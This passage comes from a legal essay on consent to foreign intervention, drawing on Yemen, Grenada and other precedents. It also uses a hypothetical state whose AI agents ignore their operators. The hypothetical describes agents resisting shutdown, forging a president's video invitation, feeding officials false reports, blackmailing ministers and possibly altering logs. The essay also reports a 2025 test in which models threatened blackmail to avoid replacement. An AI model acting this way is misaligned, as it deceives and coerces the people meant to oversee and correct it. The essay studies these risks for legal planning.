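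The dissenters also had a reasonable case that being entitled to announce the state's decisions doesn't entitle the chairman to make them alone. Paragraph F makes the council as a whole responsible for foreign policy and for managing the country militarily, and paragraph G doesn't mention cancelling treaties or sending allies home. The chairman needs the cabinet's prior approval even to ratify a minor agreement.

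If the decision belonged to the council, al-Alimi might still have won a vote. Paragraph K calls for consensus or, failing that, a simple majority, and the chairman's side wins a tie. If the other three members had supported him, the vote would have been tied four to four and his order would have stood. The reports of that day mention no vote and do not give the three members' positions.

He could have had trouble holding the vote, though. President Al-Alimi's website has a fuller translation of the declaration, *A presidential announcement for transferring powers to a presidential leadership council* (2022), which includes a quorum of the chairman and at least four members. He had at most three supporters, so he needed at least one opponent to attend, if only by video link. Members may not stay away without a serious reason, and an absent member loses his vote, but the declaration does not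 lower the quorum if members stay away anyway. His four opponents could perhaps have boycotted the meeting to block a decision they lacked the votes to defeat.

Al-Alimi said in his defence on 1 January that he had acted after "deliberate obstruction" of the consensual route and in coordination with the coalition's leadership, according to Sputnik Arabic's *رئيس مجلس القيادة اليمني* (2026). A few days later he told American officials that his decisions rested on clear constitutional powers, as Shorouk News' *العليمي* reports. The two defences are in tension, because a chairman with clear powers of his own would not need to explain why consensus had failed.

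It is hard to call his order a manifest breach under Article 46. The Emirates had helped create the council and knew its rules better than most states, but someone reading those rules in good faith could side with either camp. Besides, Article 46 allows only the state whose official overstepped to invoke the breach. The Emirates could not have used Yemen's constitutional law as a reason to stay, and four members of the council could not invoke the breach on Yemen's behalf. The order probably ended Yemen's consent to the troops. It is less certain that it also ended the defence agreement overnight, since such agreements often require notice.

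A more serious doubt is whether al-Alimi acted freely. The Crisis Group had found that council members feared Riyadh might replace them at any time, and he issued his decree a few hours after a Saudi-led air strike. An Emirati lawyer could have argued that the order was really Saudi Arabia's, but would have needed proof of pressure, because a weak government may turn to one powerful ally to get rid of another without being coerced.

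The government's split ended mainly because one side lost the fighting. On 1 January the separatists agreed to let government forces into the areas they had seized but refused to withdraw, according to Dawn. The next day, coalition air strikes killed twenty people, by the separatists' count, and al-Zubaidi announced a two-year transition to an independent southern state, TRT World reported. Saudi-backed Yemeni forces retook both governorates within two days. On 15 January the council expelled al-Bahsani, according to Saudi Gazette's *Yemen's Presidential Leadership Council dismisses Faraj Al-Bahsani from membership* (2026). The charges included violating collective responsibility, much the same accusation that he and the other dissenters had made against al-Alimi. Al-Alimi appointed two new members by decree.

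Because the chairman won, nobody has had to decide whether he was right. He also had a lot of help from Saudi Arabia, which chose whose message to treat as Yemen's and then bombed the other side. How the council made decisions was still in doubt that summer. In July al-Alimi named a new local government minister and reversed the appointment within days, which NewsYemen's *قرارات بلا توافق.. التراجع عن تعيين جعسوس يؤكد انقسام الرئاسي* took as proof that the council was still divided.

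### Grenada's Governor-General

Al-Alimi was ending a foreign presence and held an office with real powers. Sir Paul Scoon, the Governor-General of Grenada, was in a weaker position on both counts when the United States cited his request for foreign troops in 1983. As the representative of Queen Elizabeth II, the island's head of state, he had largely ceremonial duties. On 19 October soldiers killed the prime minister, Maurice Bishop, and a military council took power. American and Caribbean troops landed on 25 October against the council's wishes.

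The date of Scoon's request has never been entirely clear. His letter was dated 24 October, but he appears to have signed it only after the troops reached him on the 26th. Scoon maintained that he had asked orally before the landing. If he did, the letter merely recorded a timely request; otherwise, his approval came too late to make the landing lawful. A British House of Commons committee reported in 1984 that the timing and nature of the request were still something of a mystery.

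His powers were just as doubtful. Under Grenada's 1973 constitution, a governor-general acts on ministers' advice on nearly all matters, and Bishop's revolutionary government had suspended that constitution in 1979 but kept Scoon in his post. Scoon's defenders argued that, with the prime minister dead and no lawful cabinet left, he was the last legitimate authority on the island and must have had a reserve power to call for help. Their critics answered that a ceremonial office does not gain control of foreign policy just because the other offices are empty. The defenders' argument has some appeal for an AI crisis, in which a country's only reachable official may well be a ceremonial one. But it would also let a helper search a broken government for any official willing to sign an invitation.

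Most governments were unconvinced. Grenada's own ambassador to the United Nations condemned the landing. In the Security Council, eleven members voted for a resolution deploring it and three abstained, but the United States vetoed the resolution. On 2 November the General Assembly voted 108 to 9, with 27 abstentions, to deplore the landing as a flagrant violation of international law. The votes are not enough to establish how much Scoon's request mattered, because delegates were also weighing the regional organisation's appeal, the safety of American students on the island and their countries' positions in the Cold War. But a request that became known only after the landing, from an official with uncertain powers, clearly did little to change their minds.

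### Which message to follow

A helper that gets contradictory messages from one government could follow the highest-ranking organ, follow the constitution, or conclude that the state has not consented.

A helper that follows the highest organ can act quickly, because it only has to know who the head of state is, which it can find out even when the country's ministries are offline. This approach also fits the International Court's reluctance to make states study each other's constitutions. But rank is a poor guide to power, since the presidents of Germany and Italy, for example, outrank their heads of government but do not run foreign policy. Scoon's request, if he made it in time, would have been valid under this approach. A president with real power could also use it to get around her country's limits on her, simply by asking a friendly neighbour to intervene.

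The constitution is a better guide to what the state has decided. If a country requires its cabinet or parliament to agree before foreign soldiers enter, it presumably wants that rule to hold when its leaders are quarrelling. But foreigners have to interpret the rule, perhaps overnight, and they will be tempted to choose the reading that suits them. Yemen's declaration is short and public, but people can still honestly disagree about what it allowed the chairman to do. In Grenada the constitution was not even in force. A domestic court could settle such questions, but probably not while the power supply is failing.

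Treating a contradiction as no consent follows from the rule that consent must be clear. It also means the helper does not have to take sides. But it gives any single dissenter a veto. The Yemeni dispute would still have ended with the Emiratis leaving, since a divided government would not have clearly agreed to their presence. But if al-Zubaidi alone had wanted the Emirati troops out, one member of eight could have sent away an ally on whom the other seven depended. A hostile power could deprive a country of outside help by bribing just one minister.

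The intervening state can narrow the veto by disregarding objections from people whose agreement the inviting state does not need, such as a junior minister or a council member whose colleagues can outvote him. A prime minister's objection would count if the constitution arguably requires his agreement. For armed force, the best rule is probably to follow the constitution where its meaning is plain and, where its meaning is unclear, to treat the contradiction as no consent. Rank alone should not decide the matter. This rule would sometimes keep out help that a country badly needs, but the alternative lets the state that wants to send troops choose which official to believe.

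### A dispute over the shutdown

Suppose that by Wednesday evening in Arvenia the agents still ignore their operators, but most of the lights are on and the pharmacies are being paid. The president thinks the agents are entrenching themselves and wants them shut down. Arvenia's soldiers are spread across the country keeping order, so she asks Tolmark to disconnect the data centre by hand, using the two hundred troops she declined on Tuesday. An hour later the prime minister calls Tolmark's ambassador and forbids any soldier to cross the border. He accepts that she is president, but he believes the agents are keeping the hospitals supplied and that shutting the agents down would kill more people than leaving them on.

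If Tolmark follows the highest organ, its soldiers cross the border that night. If the prime minister turns out to be right, the damage would be hard to undo the next morning, because Arvenian staff are out of practice at running the grid by hand.

If Tolmark follows Arvenia's constitution, the answer depends on the wording. The constitution might make the president commander-in-chief but require the cabinet's agreement before foreign troops enter. These clauses are compatible, since she commands Arvenia's army and not Tolmark's. A lawyer at the embassy could quickly work that out, so an invitation without a cabinet vote would be a manifest breach. The president could put her request to the cabinet, and if it outvoted the prime minister, the soldiers could come. If the constitution instead mentioned only her command of the army and the government's general responsibility for security, the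 lawyer would have the same difficulty as anyone reading Yemen's declaration.

Treating the contradiction as no consent would keep the soldiers out, but Tolmark would still not be neutral, because the agents would keep running, as the prime minister wants. In a dispute over whether to shut an AI down, a veto over foreign troops can also block the shutdown. If the agents are adversarial, they may use the delay to copy themselves to other countries.

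Even so, Tolmark should wait unless Arvenia's constitution plainly gives the president this decision. Arvenia has its own ways to settle the argument. The cabinet can vote, parliament can remove the prime minister, and the president can recall a few dozen of her own soldiers to cut the power. Sending in Tolmark's troops would take the decision away from all of them, though Arvenians would bear the consequences.

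Meanwhile, the two leaders may agree on more than their telephone calls suggest. Tolmark could ask each of them in writing what help they would accept, and provide only what appears in both answers. Both would probably allow the twelve engineers to read the agents' logs, look for copies elsewhere and teach Arvenian staff to run the grid by hand. That training would also remove much of the prime minister's reason for objecting to a shutdown. The ambassador should also ask him how he knows that the hospitals are well supplied. If he read it in a report that came through the data centre, someone should check it by telephoning a hospital.

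## When the AI influences those who consent or refuse

Suppose the ambassador does telephone a hospital. The duty manager says it has been running on generators since Tuesday, no fuel has arrived, and the generators will stop by morning. The prime minister's report was false. He is entitled to object to foreign troops, nobody has bribed or frightened him, and he wants to keep patients alive. But he is refusing Tolmark's soldiers because of something the agents told him.

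An AI system could influence an invitation or a refusal by giving officials false information, as in this case, by persuading them, or by becoming an adviser whose work they no longer check. It could also threaten them, for instance with revealing something private, or bypass them and send a message in their name. An agent that marks every delivery as complete because of a fault would mislead the prime minister just as badly as one that did so deliberately to avoid being shut down.

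### Forged invitations

At two on Thursday morning, while Arvenia's president is asleep, the agents make a video call to Tolmark's ambassador. They imitate the president's face and voice and invite the two hundred soldiers. No Arvenian official has done anything, so Arvenia has not consented, and there is no decision whose quality anyone could examine.

Treaty law has a close parallel. *Coercion of a Representative of a State*, a scholarly commentary on Article 51 of the Vienna Convention, distinguishes an official who signs out of fear from one whose hand is physically forced to sign. The frightened official still makes a choice, though not a free one. When the hand is forced, the official makes no choice, and the commentary regards the resulting treaty as non-existent rather than defective. A synthetic video of a president giving consent is closer to this second case, because the president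 has not acted at all.

The difference matters to a helper that acted honestly. Under Article 69 of the Vienna Convention, if a treaty turns out to be invalid, acts that a party performed in good faith before anyone raised the defect do not become unlawful for that reason alone. By analogy, if engineers came on a real invitation based on bad data, their earlier presence would not become unlawful once the error was raised. Soldiers who came because of a forged call would probably lack that protection, because there was never any consent to rely on, and the International Law Commission's 2001 articles do not include honest mistake among their excuses. This is hard on a neighbour fooled by a convincing forgery, but Tolmark could have sent someone to the president's house before it sent two hundred soldiers, while Arvenia had no chance to prevent the mistake.

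A message may also be partly genuine. If the president writes "twelve engineers" and the agents change this to "two hundred soldiers", she has consented only to the engineers.

Forgeries of this sort already circulate. In March 2022 hackers placed a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky on a Ukrainian news site, in which he appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. It was crude and he disowned it within minutes. In 2025 the US State Department warned its embassies that someone had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing in messages to at least three foreign ministers. That attempt is closer to the Arvenian case, because a foreign minister can bind a state. (How governments could authenticate an invitation is a matter for planning before a crisis.)

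### False information

If an official really did make the decision, the next question is whether it has a defect that the law recognises. Perisic notes that the International Law Commission looked to the rules on treaties for the answer. Lieblich goes further and treats an invited intervention as itself an international agreement, governed by the law of international agreements as well as the law on force. On either view, the analysis starts with Articles 48 to 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

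| What the AI does | Nearest rule | Does the rule fit if the AI acts for no state? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an official false information | Error, Article 48 | Yes, unless the state helped to cause the error or had warning of it |
| Deceives an official deliberately | Fraud, Article 49 | No, because the deceiver must be another negotiating state |
| Pays an official | Corruption, Article 50 | No, for the same reason |
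| Threatens an official personally | Coercion of a representative, Article 51 | Probably |
| Threatens the whole country | Coercion of a state, Article 52 | Doubtful, because the article refers to the Charter's ban on force, which binds states |
| Persuades an official, or becomes an adviser nobody checks | None | Only through error, if the official relied on a false fact |

Under Article 48, a state can invoke an error about a fact that it assumed to be true and that formed an "essential basis" of its consent. The other side need not have made the same mistake or caused it. There is little practice. The International Law Commission's 1966 commentary in *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* reports that almost all the recorded cases concern geography, and most of those concern maps.

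A state cannot invoke an error if its own conduct contributed to the error, or if the circumstances put it on notice of a possible error. In the Preah Vihear case, the International Court of Justice also barred the plea when the state could have avoided the error. The International Law Commission left out this third bar because it thought that including all three would leave very little of the rule.

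Even the narrower exceptions are a serious problem for Arvenia. Its government chose to route ministry messages through the agents and let its staff forget how to manage without them, so it arguably contributed to any resulting error. By Wednesday everyone also knew that the agents no longer obeyed their operators, so anyone who then relied on a report from the data centre had some warning that it might be false. Article 48 therefore protects a government most before it suspects its own systems, and much less once the crisis is obvious.

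Fraud would be a more useful argument for Arvenia, since Article 49 has no exception for a victim who should have been more careful. But it requires "the fraudulent conduct of another negotiating State". If the agents deceive Arvenia's president into inviting Tolmark, and Tolmark is unaware of the deception, that requirement is not met, because Tolmark has committed no fraud and the agents are not a state.

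### Should fraud cover a deceiving AI?

One could argue that this limit exists only because the drafters of 1966 were thinking of dishonest diplomats. An AI that writes a government's reports has far better opportunities to deceive it than a foreign ambassador does. The Commission also deliberately left practice and the courts to work out the precise scope of fraud.

The Commission left open, though, which conduct counts as fraudulent. The requirement that the culprit be the other party seems deliberate, at least for the neighbouring rule on corruption, where the commentary says that a bribe counts only if it can be attributed to the other negotiating state. The Commission treated fraud separately from error because it thought that fraud destroys "the whole basis of mutual confidence between the parties". That also suggests the requirement is deliberate, since an AI's lie to Arvenia gives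 Arvenia no reason to distrust Tolmark.

Arvenia also needs the rule less than a party to a treaty would. A treaty can bind a state for decades, so a deceived state may have no way out except to prove fraud. The president can end an ordinary invitation immediately and send the engineers home without proving that anyone deceived her. The remaining dispute would be whether their earlier work was lawful, and if Tolmark acted honestly, it has a good claim to protection on that point.

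It therefore seems better to leave the rule on fraud as it is and apply the exceptions to error less strictly. A government that knows its systems are unreliable still has to rely on some reports, and it cannot tell from a general warning which one is false. A fair test would be whether it made the checks that were possible at the time. The prime minister would do badly on this test because he could have telephoned a hospital on Wednesday evening, while a minister with no working telephone would do better.

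Tolmark can't claim innocence if it knows about the deception. Suppose its cyber unit has learned that a report given to the president is false, and the ambassador lets her rely on it because it makes her more likely to accept troops. The Commission defined fraudulent conduct to include "deceitful proceedings" as well as false statements, so Tolmark's silence might qualify. If Tolmark had planted the report, this would be ordinary fraud.

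AI agents that settle Arvenia's payments could bribe an official to consent by crediting money to his account. Under the text of Article 50, his consent would still be valid as long as Tolmark had no part in the bribe. Arvenia would then depend on another official to discover the payment and withdraw the consent.

It should also do so promptly. Under Article 45, a state that learns the facts and carries on as though its consent were valid can lose the right to invoke error, fraud or corruption, though not coercion.

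### Threats against officials and against the country

In the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 826th meeting* (1966), one speaker contrasted the trickery of fraud with coercion, which he called "an open, outright threat". Article 51 gives no legal effect to consent procured through acts or threats against a state's representative, and it does not specify who must have acted or made the threats.

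*Coercion of a Representative of a State* concludes that the origin of the threat is irrelevant, whether it came from a third state, an international organisation or private individuals of any nationality. The article was not written with machines in mind, but its reasoning extends easily to them because it is concerned with the official's fear. A minister who receives an anonymous message about her private life may not know whether a person or an AI agent wrote it, and she will be just as frightened in either case.

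The threat has to affect the official personally. It may concern her life, property, family, reputation or career, and blackmail over private facts is enough. It need not be the only reason she agreed, but the state that wants to undo the consent has to prove that the threat frightened her and that the fear contributed to her decision.

AI models have attempted blackmail in tests. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic placed leading models from several developers in a simulated firm, where they read emails suggesting that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace them. Many of the models threatened to expose him, some of them in most test runs. The scenario was contrived and left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so it is weak evidence about how often an AI would attempt blackmail in a real ministry.

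The rules on coercion fit threats against the population badly. At a night meeting in Berlin in March 1939, Hitler threatened both President Emil Hácha of Czechoslovakia and the city of Prague. The French ambassador wrote that German ministers chased Hácha and his foreign minister around the table where the documents lay, pressing pens into their hands. Hácha signed, and Bohemia and Moravia became a German protectorate. Lawyers now place the coercion of Hácha himself under Article 51 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. They place the threat to bomb Prague under Article 52, because it was a threat of force by one state against another.

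Suppose the agents tell Arvenia's president that they will cut power to every hospital unless she sends Tolmark's engineers home. This is not a threat against her personally, and it is not clearly a threat of force in violation of the UN Charter. If her son is a patient, however, Article 51 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies. A rule that depends on whether her son is in hospital is hard to defend, and there is a good case for extending the analogy to cover this threat even if he is not. A threat to thousands of patients takes away her freedom to decide at least as much as a threat to her reputation would.

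### Persuasion and dependence

The law of treaties has no remedy for a state whose representative was merely persuaded to agree. That makes sense between diplomats, who are supposed to persuade each other. When an AI does the persuading, this could be the largest gap in the law, because persuasion leaves no false document or threatening message to find.

The best evidence on how persuasive these systems are comes from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated it again. Most of these conversations lasted about 15 minutes.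 A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved opinion about 14 points more than the control conversation did. Ordinary people moved it 4.7 points, and a group of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it 8.3, although the debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and stood to win cash prizes. Forty-three of the debaters then trained with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their result rose to 9.7 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI raised donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

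Hackenburg and colleagues trace the advantage mainly to volume. The AI wrote replies of almost 300 words in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 50. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the trained debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted its effect, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of what they were told was inaccurate.

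These participants were paid online volunteers, whereas a prime minister has advisers, more at stake and usually more knowledge. Knowledge helped only a little in the experiments, where the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The effects also faded, with an initial shift of 12.9 points shrinking to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. That is reassuring for elections, but much less so for an invitation that a president has to accept or refuse the same day. The result on volume suggests a simple precaution, showing the cabinet AI advice only as a single printed page, but nobody has tested this on ministers.

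Governments are already taking some of this advice. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often consulted chatbots for a second opinion, though his office said he gave them no sensitive information. In September that year Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as minister of state and announced that it would take over decisions on public tenders. The presidential decree made Rama himself responsible for creating and running it. Diella's title is therefore little evidence of who could bind Albania, and Diella could not admit foreign troops. But the appointment shows that a government was willing, at least publicly, to let software decide matters of state. Little is known about how far ministers elsewhere follow their systems' recommendations.

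An AI can influence a president who relies on it, even without clever arguments. If one system writes the situation report, lists the options and estimates the deaths from each, it may leave the president only one realistic option, even though the president is free to choose.

### Governments that could not say no

States have often had to judge consent from people under someone else's control. When Soviet troops attacked Budapest on 4 November 1956, Prime Minister Imre Nagy protested on the radio. Moscow relied on a request from János Kádár, who announced a rival government that same morning. Soviet troops had also moved in October. Several days later, András Hegedüs, whom Nagy had replaced as prime minister, signed a request for that earlier intervention and backdated it.

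In Czechoslovakia in 1968, the invitation was a secret letter from five hard-line communists who had no authority to speak for the state. Soviet forces seized the country's actual leaders, flew them to Moscow and kept them there until almost all had signed an agreement. That autumn Czechoslovakia concluded a treaty that let Soviet troops stay. *Coercion of a Representative of a State* suggests that the treaty may be classified as a product of coercion. The same commentary mentions a 1971 memorandum in which the ruler of Sharjah accepted Iranian troops on the island of Abu Musa. The Arab League and the United Arab Emirates have since called the memorandum void for coercion, but Iran still holds the island.

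In Afghanistan, the leader, Hafizullah Amin, may have consented but was deceived about what the Soviet troops would do. Perisic writes that the Soviet Union invaded in December 1979 without Amin's prior consent. But Soviet records made public after the Cold War show that Afghan leaders, including Amin, had repeatedly asked for Soviet troops that year, and he seems to have believed that the arriving soldiers would protect him. They killed him two days later. If he did consent, it was to being protected, and the Soviet Union could hardly have relied on consent it had obtained by fraud.

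Venezuela's consent in 2026 is harder to judge. American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in January, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over. The next day, President Trump said in an interview that she would pay a very big price, probably bigger than Maduro's, if she did not do what was right. In June her government and the United States carried out the joint operation that killed the leader of the gang Tren de Aragua.

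Article 51 describes a public threat against the person who speaks for the state, and the raid that preceded the threat raises the question of Article 52 as well. But Rodríguez was already Maduro's deputy, so the United States did not have to bring a successor with its troops, as the Soviet Union did in Kabul, and her government may have had its own reasons to want a gang leader dead. Anyone challenging the agreement would have to show that fear helped produce it five months later. Venezuela is best placed to show this, but its government is unlikely to try if it is still afraid.

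In most of these cases, outsiders could disregard the invitation because the state that benefited from it had captured or frightened the people who gave it. In an AI crisis, the state that benefits would usually have done nothing to the people who invite it. The agents might control what Arvenia's president sees, for example, while Tolmark is entirely honest. The precedents are therefore little help in deciding how to treat an innocent helper, but they suggest that it is sensible to ask whether the person who consented could have refused.

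### Why a compromised refusal does not become consent

If the president's acceptance turns out to be void, the ban on entry applies again and Tolmark has to leave. But if the prime minister's refusal is void, that alone doesn't allow Tolmark to enter, because it still has no valid acceptance.

Even if the prime minister's refusal is void, Tolmark may not enter. Only consent lifts the ban on entry, so a void refusal leaves Tolmark where it would have been had he said nothing. To claim permission, Tolmark would have to argue that he would have agreed if he had known the truth, which is presumed consent. That would also be a poor guess, because a prime minister who learned that the hospitals had no fuel might ask for fuel lorries instead.

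Disregarding a refusal can still allow an invitation to stand when someone else's consent is enough. If Arvenia's constitution let the president admit foreign troops unless the prime minister objected, and his objection had been forged or extracted by blackmail, the president's invitation might stand. If the constitution instead required his agreement, the invitation would still lack it even after his objection was disregarded.

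Withdrawal of consent is an exception to the asymmetry. Suppose the president has validly admitted the engineers until Friday, and on Thursday she orders them out because of a false report. If that order is void, her earlier consent revives, so cancelling a refusal can leave valid consent in place. Tolmark would then have a respectable legal argument for staying. But any occupying force could make the same argument by claiming that somebody had misled the host. The engineers should therefore obey a genuine order to leave and argue afterwards. If they suspect a forgery, they can stop work and check with her in person before leaving.

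### The AI's veto

The main objection is that this gives the AI a veto over foreign help. An agent that resists being shut down needs to win over, deceive or frighten only one official whose agreement the constitution requires, and foreign help will then be unlawful. The more skilfully it does this, the safer it is. Other states will have respected Arvenia's sovereignty even though its real government had no say in the matter. People in other countries, whom nobody in Arvenia represents, may also suffer when the agents spread.

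This is a real drawback, and in a bad enough case it could be catastrophic. But if Tolmark could set aside a refusal because an AI had influenced it, hardly any refusal would be safe. Ministers in many countries now read briefings that software helped to write, so a state that wanted to invade could nearly always find some influence. The same state would be making the accusation, on evidence that others might be unable to inspect, and its troops would have arrived before anyone could check. In 1968 Moscow justified its invasion of Czechoslovakia by citing the danger of counter-revolution there, and a doctrine of compromised refusals would have given it another justification.

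An adversarial AI could also exploit the doctrine by planting evidence that the president was under its influence. This could provoke a neighbour into invading, and the resulting chaos might help the AI more than her refusal to consent did.

The veto is also narrower than the objection implies. Arvenians can overrule or replace the official, the Security Council can act without him, and Tolmark and other countries remain free to act on their own soil. The reply seems convincing when intervention means sending soldiers. It is less convincing when a remote operation could suspend an agent in minutes without anybody crossing a border. If states ever accept an exception, they will probably start with such operations.

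### Who could prove it

As with Article 46, only the state whose consent was defective can invoke Articles 48 to 50. By analogy, Arvenia could claim that an AI had misled its prime minister, but Tolmark could not make that claim on Arvenia's behalf. This does not settle who speaks for Arvenia when its leaders may be under the AI's influence.

Some constitutions have a procedure for declaring a leader unable to do the job. Under the Twenty-fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet can declare this of the president. The procedure was meant mainly for illness, and no cabinet has ever used it. Applying it to a healthy president who believes a false report would be a stretch, and the cabinet might have read the same report. Nobody has settled how many members of a collective body must be under threat before its decision is void. *Coercion of a Representative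 of a State* illustrates this problem with the Polish parliament that foreign troops surrounded during the partitions of Poland. For a cabinet, a workable test would be whether the vote would have gone the other way without the threatened ministers.

An outside body would look more impartial but would probably be too slow. The UN committee that examined Hungary's supposed invitation reported in June 1957, seven months after the invasion.

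The evidence needed depends on what the AI did. A forgery is the easiest to expose, because the official can appear and deny it. False information can be checked against something outside the system, such as a hospital's fuel gauge. Blackmail usually comes to light only if the victim admits it, which may reveal what he was trying to hide. Persuasion is almost impossible to prove in a single case. Hackenburg and colleagues could measure it only by comparing thousands of people with a control group, which can't be done for one prime minister. The data centre's logs might help with any of these, but the agents may have altered them. The experts best able to read the logs may also be the engineers whose entry is in dispute.

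Having the official decide again is often more practical than proving what influenced the first decision. He would do so away from the AI system, on paper, using facts that people had checked by telephone or in person, and in front of colleagues who could ask for his reasons. If he reaches the same decision, other states should accept it, even if an AI first suggested it. The method works equally well for an acceptance and a refusal, so it doesn't favour those offering to help. It cannot help an official who is still afraid, though a private conversation with a trusted colleague might.

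### A second decision in Arvenia

On Wednesday night the ambassador drives to the prime minister's house and tells him what the hospital said. He also gives him the phone numbers of three other hospitals, so that the prime minister doesn't have to take a foreign diplomat's word for it. Two of those hospitals have fuel and one does not.

He might now drop his objection. If the president's invitation is still open and the constitution requires nothing more, Tolmark's soldiers may then cross the border, with permission based on facts that Arvenians have checked. Or he might maintain his objection because nobody has yet shown him that Arvenian staff can run the grid by hand. His refusal would then no longer depend on the false report, and Tolmark can keep its soldiers at home and send fuel with the government's permission.

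He might also refuse without giving a reason and ask the ambassador to leave. Suppose an hour later he tells the president that he has received a message containing his private bank records and a warning not to let anyone near the data centre. His refusal is now clearly compromised, but Tolmark still has no permission to enter. The president does have grounds to ask him to stand aside, and if the constitution allows it, his deputy can decide in his place.

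The agents could also try to bring foreign troops in. In another version of Thursday morning, the president receives a false police report that armed men are driving towards the data centre, and she invites Tolmark's soldiers to guard it. The soldiers then stand between Arvenia's own technicians and the power switch, which protects the agents better than a refusal would.

At noon she reaches the police chief by radio and learns that he sent no such report. She can tell the commander to withdraw his soldiers without proving error or finding out whether the agents invented the report or re-sent an old one. If he had no reason to doubt her invitation, his troops were probably there lawfully until she told him to withdraw them. If she instead keeps them for another week because they are useful at the gate, she will have a hard time arguing later that she never really agreed.

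## Consent given before the crisis

Arvenia's officials have had to make decisions about foreign help in a few hours, while telephones were failing and false reports were coming in. They could have made some of those decisions a year earlier. Advance consent is consent that a state gives before a crisis, by treaty or standing instrument, to help it may need later. The International Law Commission's objection to presumed consent does not apply, because the state has expressed its agreement. Suppose Arvenia's parliament ratifies a treaty that lets Tolmark send engineers if no minister answers for twelve hours. Tolmark then only has to check that no minister has answered in that time, rather than guess what Arvenia would have wanted.

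States have long made such treaties, though not always freely. In 1903 Cuba agreed that the United States could intervene to protect "life, property, and individual liberty", and President Theodore Roosevelt used the treaty to justify sending troops in 1906. A new treaty in 1934 dropped the provision. According to *Consent-Based Humanitarian Intervention* (2013), most states had turned away from these arrangements by the mid-twentieth century because critics accused the stronger parties of using them for colonial ends. Regional organisations, especially in Africa, have since revived them.

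### Whether a later government can take it back

Wippman considers a hypothetical treaty that the lawyer Tom Farer devised. Under this treaty, some Caribbean democracies agree with members of NATO that if anyone seizes power unconstitutionally in one of them, the other parties may send troops to restore the elected government. They may act at the request of the ousted officials or, if nobody can communicate with those officials, by a two-thirds vote. Farer thought the intervention would be lawful because the target state had already consented. His voting rule is useful for an AI crisis because it covers a government that cannot respond to a request for consent.

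Wippman agrees only in part. He writes that an effective government can ordinarily revoke its consent, and the foreign troops must then leave. But if the people who seized power have not consolidated their control, or other states still recognise the old government, he thinks they should not be able to revoke the state's consent on their own. On this argument, leaders who had just taken power in a coup could not revoke consent given by treaty, but an effective government probably could.

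Other lawyers object that the ban on force is peremptory, so states cannot contract out of it. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when the parties conclude it. The American lawyer Louis Henkin applied this rule to the 1989 invasion of Panama. Even if Panama had signed a treaty letting the United States intervene, he wrote, the treaty would have been void. Article 103 of the UN Charter seems to support him, because it gives Charter obligations priority over those in any other agreement.

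Henkin's argument is too broad. If a president can lawfully invite troops during a crisis, it is hard to see why a treaty that records the same invitation in advance should be void from the start. Buchan and Tsagourias (2023), in *Intervention by invitation and the scope of state consent*, share the view that consent takes a use of force outside the Article 2(4) prohibition. If so, the treaty does not conflict with the Charter. The International Law Commission (2022) also included the prohibition of aggression, rather than of all uses of force, in its list of peremptory norms, though it did not claim that the list was complete.

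Lieblich's objection is narrower and harder to answer. He accepts that a state can consent to force by treaty, but argues that once it withdraws that consent, any further force violates Article 2(4), whatever the treaty provides. The Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein likewise thinks a state may withdraw consent at any point, even if the treaty forbids it.

*Consent-Based Humanitarian Intervention* replies that this misunderstands sovereignty, because the power to make a binding promise is part of being sovereign. A state that agrees to future intervention has, in the paper's words, "tied itself to the mast". Under the Vienna Convention, a state that wants to invalidate a treaty must notify the other parties and normally wait three months. The paper adds that a state cannot stop a Security Council intervention by renouncing the UN Charter the night before. In the Congo's case against Uganda, the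 International Court of Justice let the Congo withdraw its consent without formalities because that consent did not come from a treaty. The paper infers that withdrawing consent given by treaty might require formalities.

The comparison with the Charter is weak because the Charter contains both the ban on force and the Security Council's powers. A Council mandate was therefore always an exception to the ban, but a treaty between Arvenia and Tolmark has no such standing. The inference from the Congo case is reasonable, but the Court never had to decide the point.

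Egypt revoked its consent to the UN Emergency Force in May 1967 and told it to leave its territory. Ten years earlier, Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld had recorded an understanding that the force would stay until both Egypt and the UN considered its task complete. His successor, U Thant, nevertheless concluded that the UN was legally required to withdraw the force, and war between Egypt and Israel began within three weeks. Wippman suggests interpreting the right to revoke consent as including a duty to give reasonable notice, so that everyone can prepare for the departure.

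Lieblich and Dinstein seem to be right about soldiers, as long as the government that revokes consent really governs. Troops who stay against its wishes under an old treaty look very much like an occupying army, and a helper with bad intentions would welcome the treaty as an excuse to stay. The answer should be different for Tolmark's engineers. They use no force, so the peremptory ban does not affect them and the ordinary law of treaties applies. If Arvenia promises to give them six hours' notice, a later government should have to keep that promise like any other.

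### Treaties that allow troops

The treaties below all provide for foreign troops, but they differ in how much they leave to the state that receives them.

| Instrument | Trigger | Who decides | Does the text require a fresh request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty of Guarantee for Cyprus, 1960, Article IV | A breach of the treaty, which protects Cyprus's independence and constitution | Each guarantor, if joint action proves impossible | No |
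| African Union Constitutive Act, Article 4(h) | War crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity | The Assembly of heads of state and government | No |
| African Union Constitutive Act, Article 4(j) | A member's wish to restore peace and security | The African Union, once the member asks | Yes |
| ECOWAS Protocol of 1999, Article 25 | Several, including the overthrow of an elected government | The bloc's Mediation and Security Council | No |
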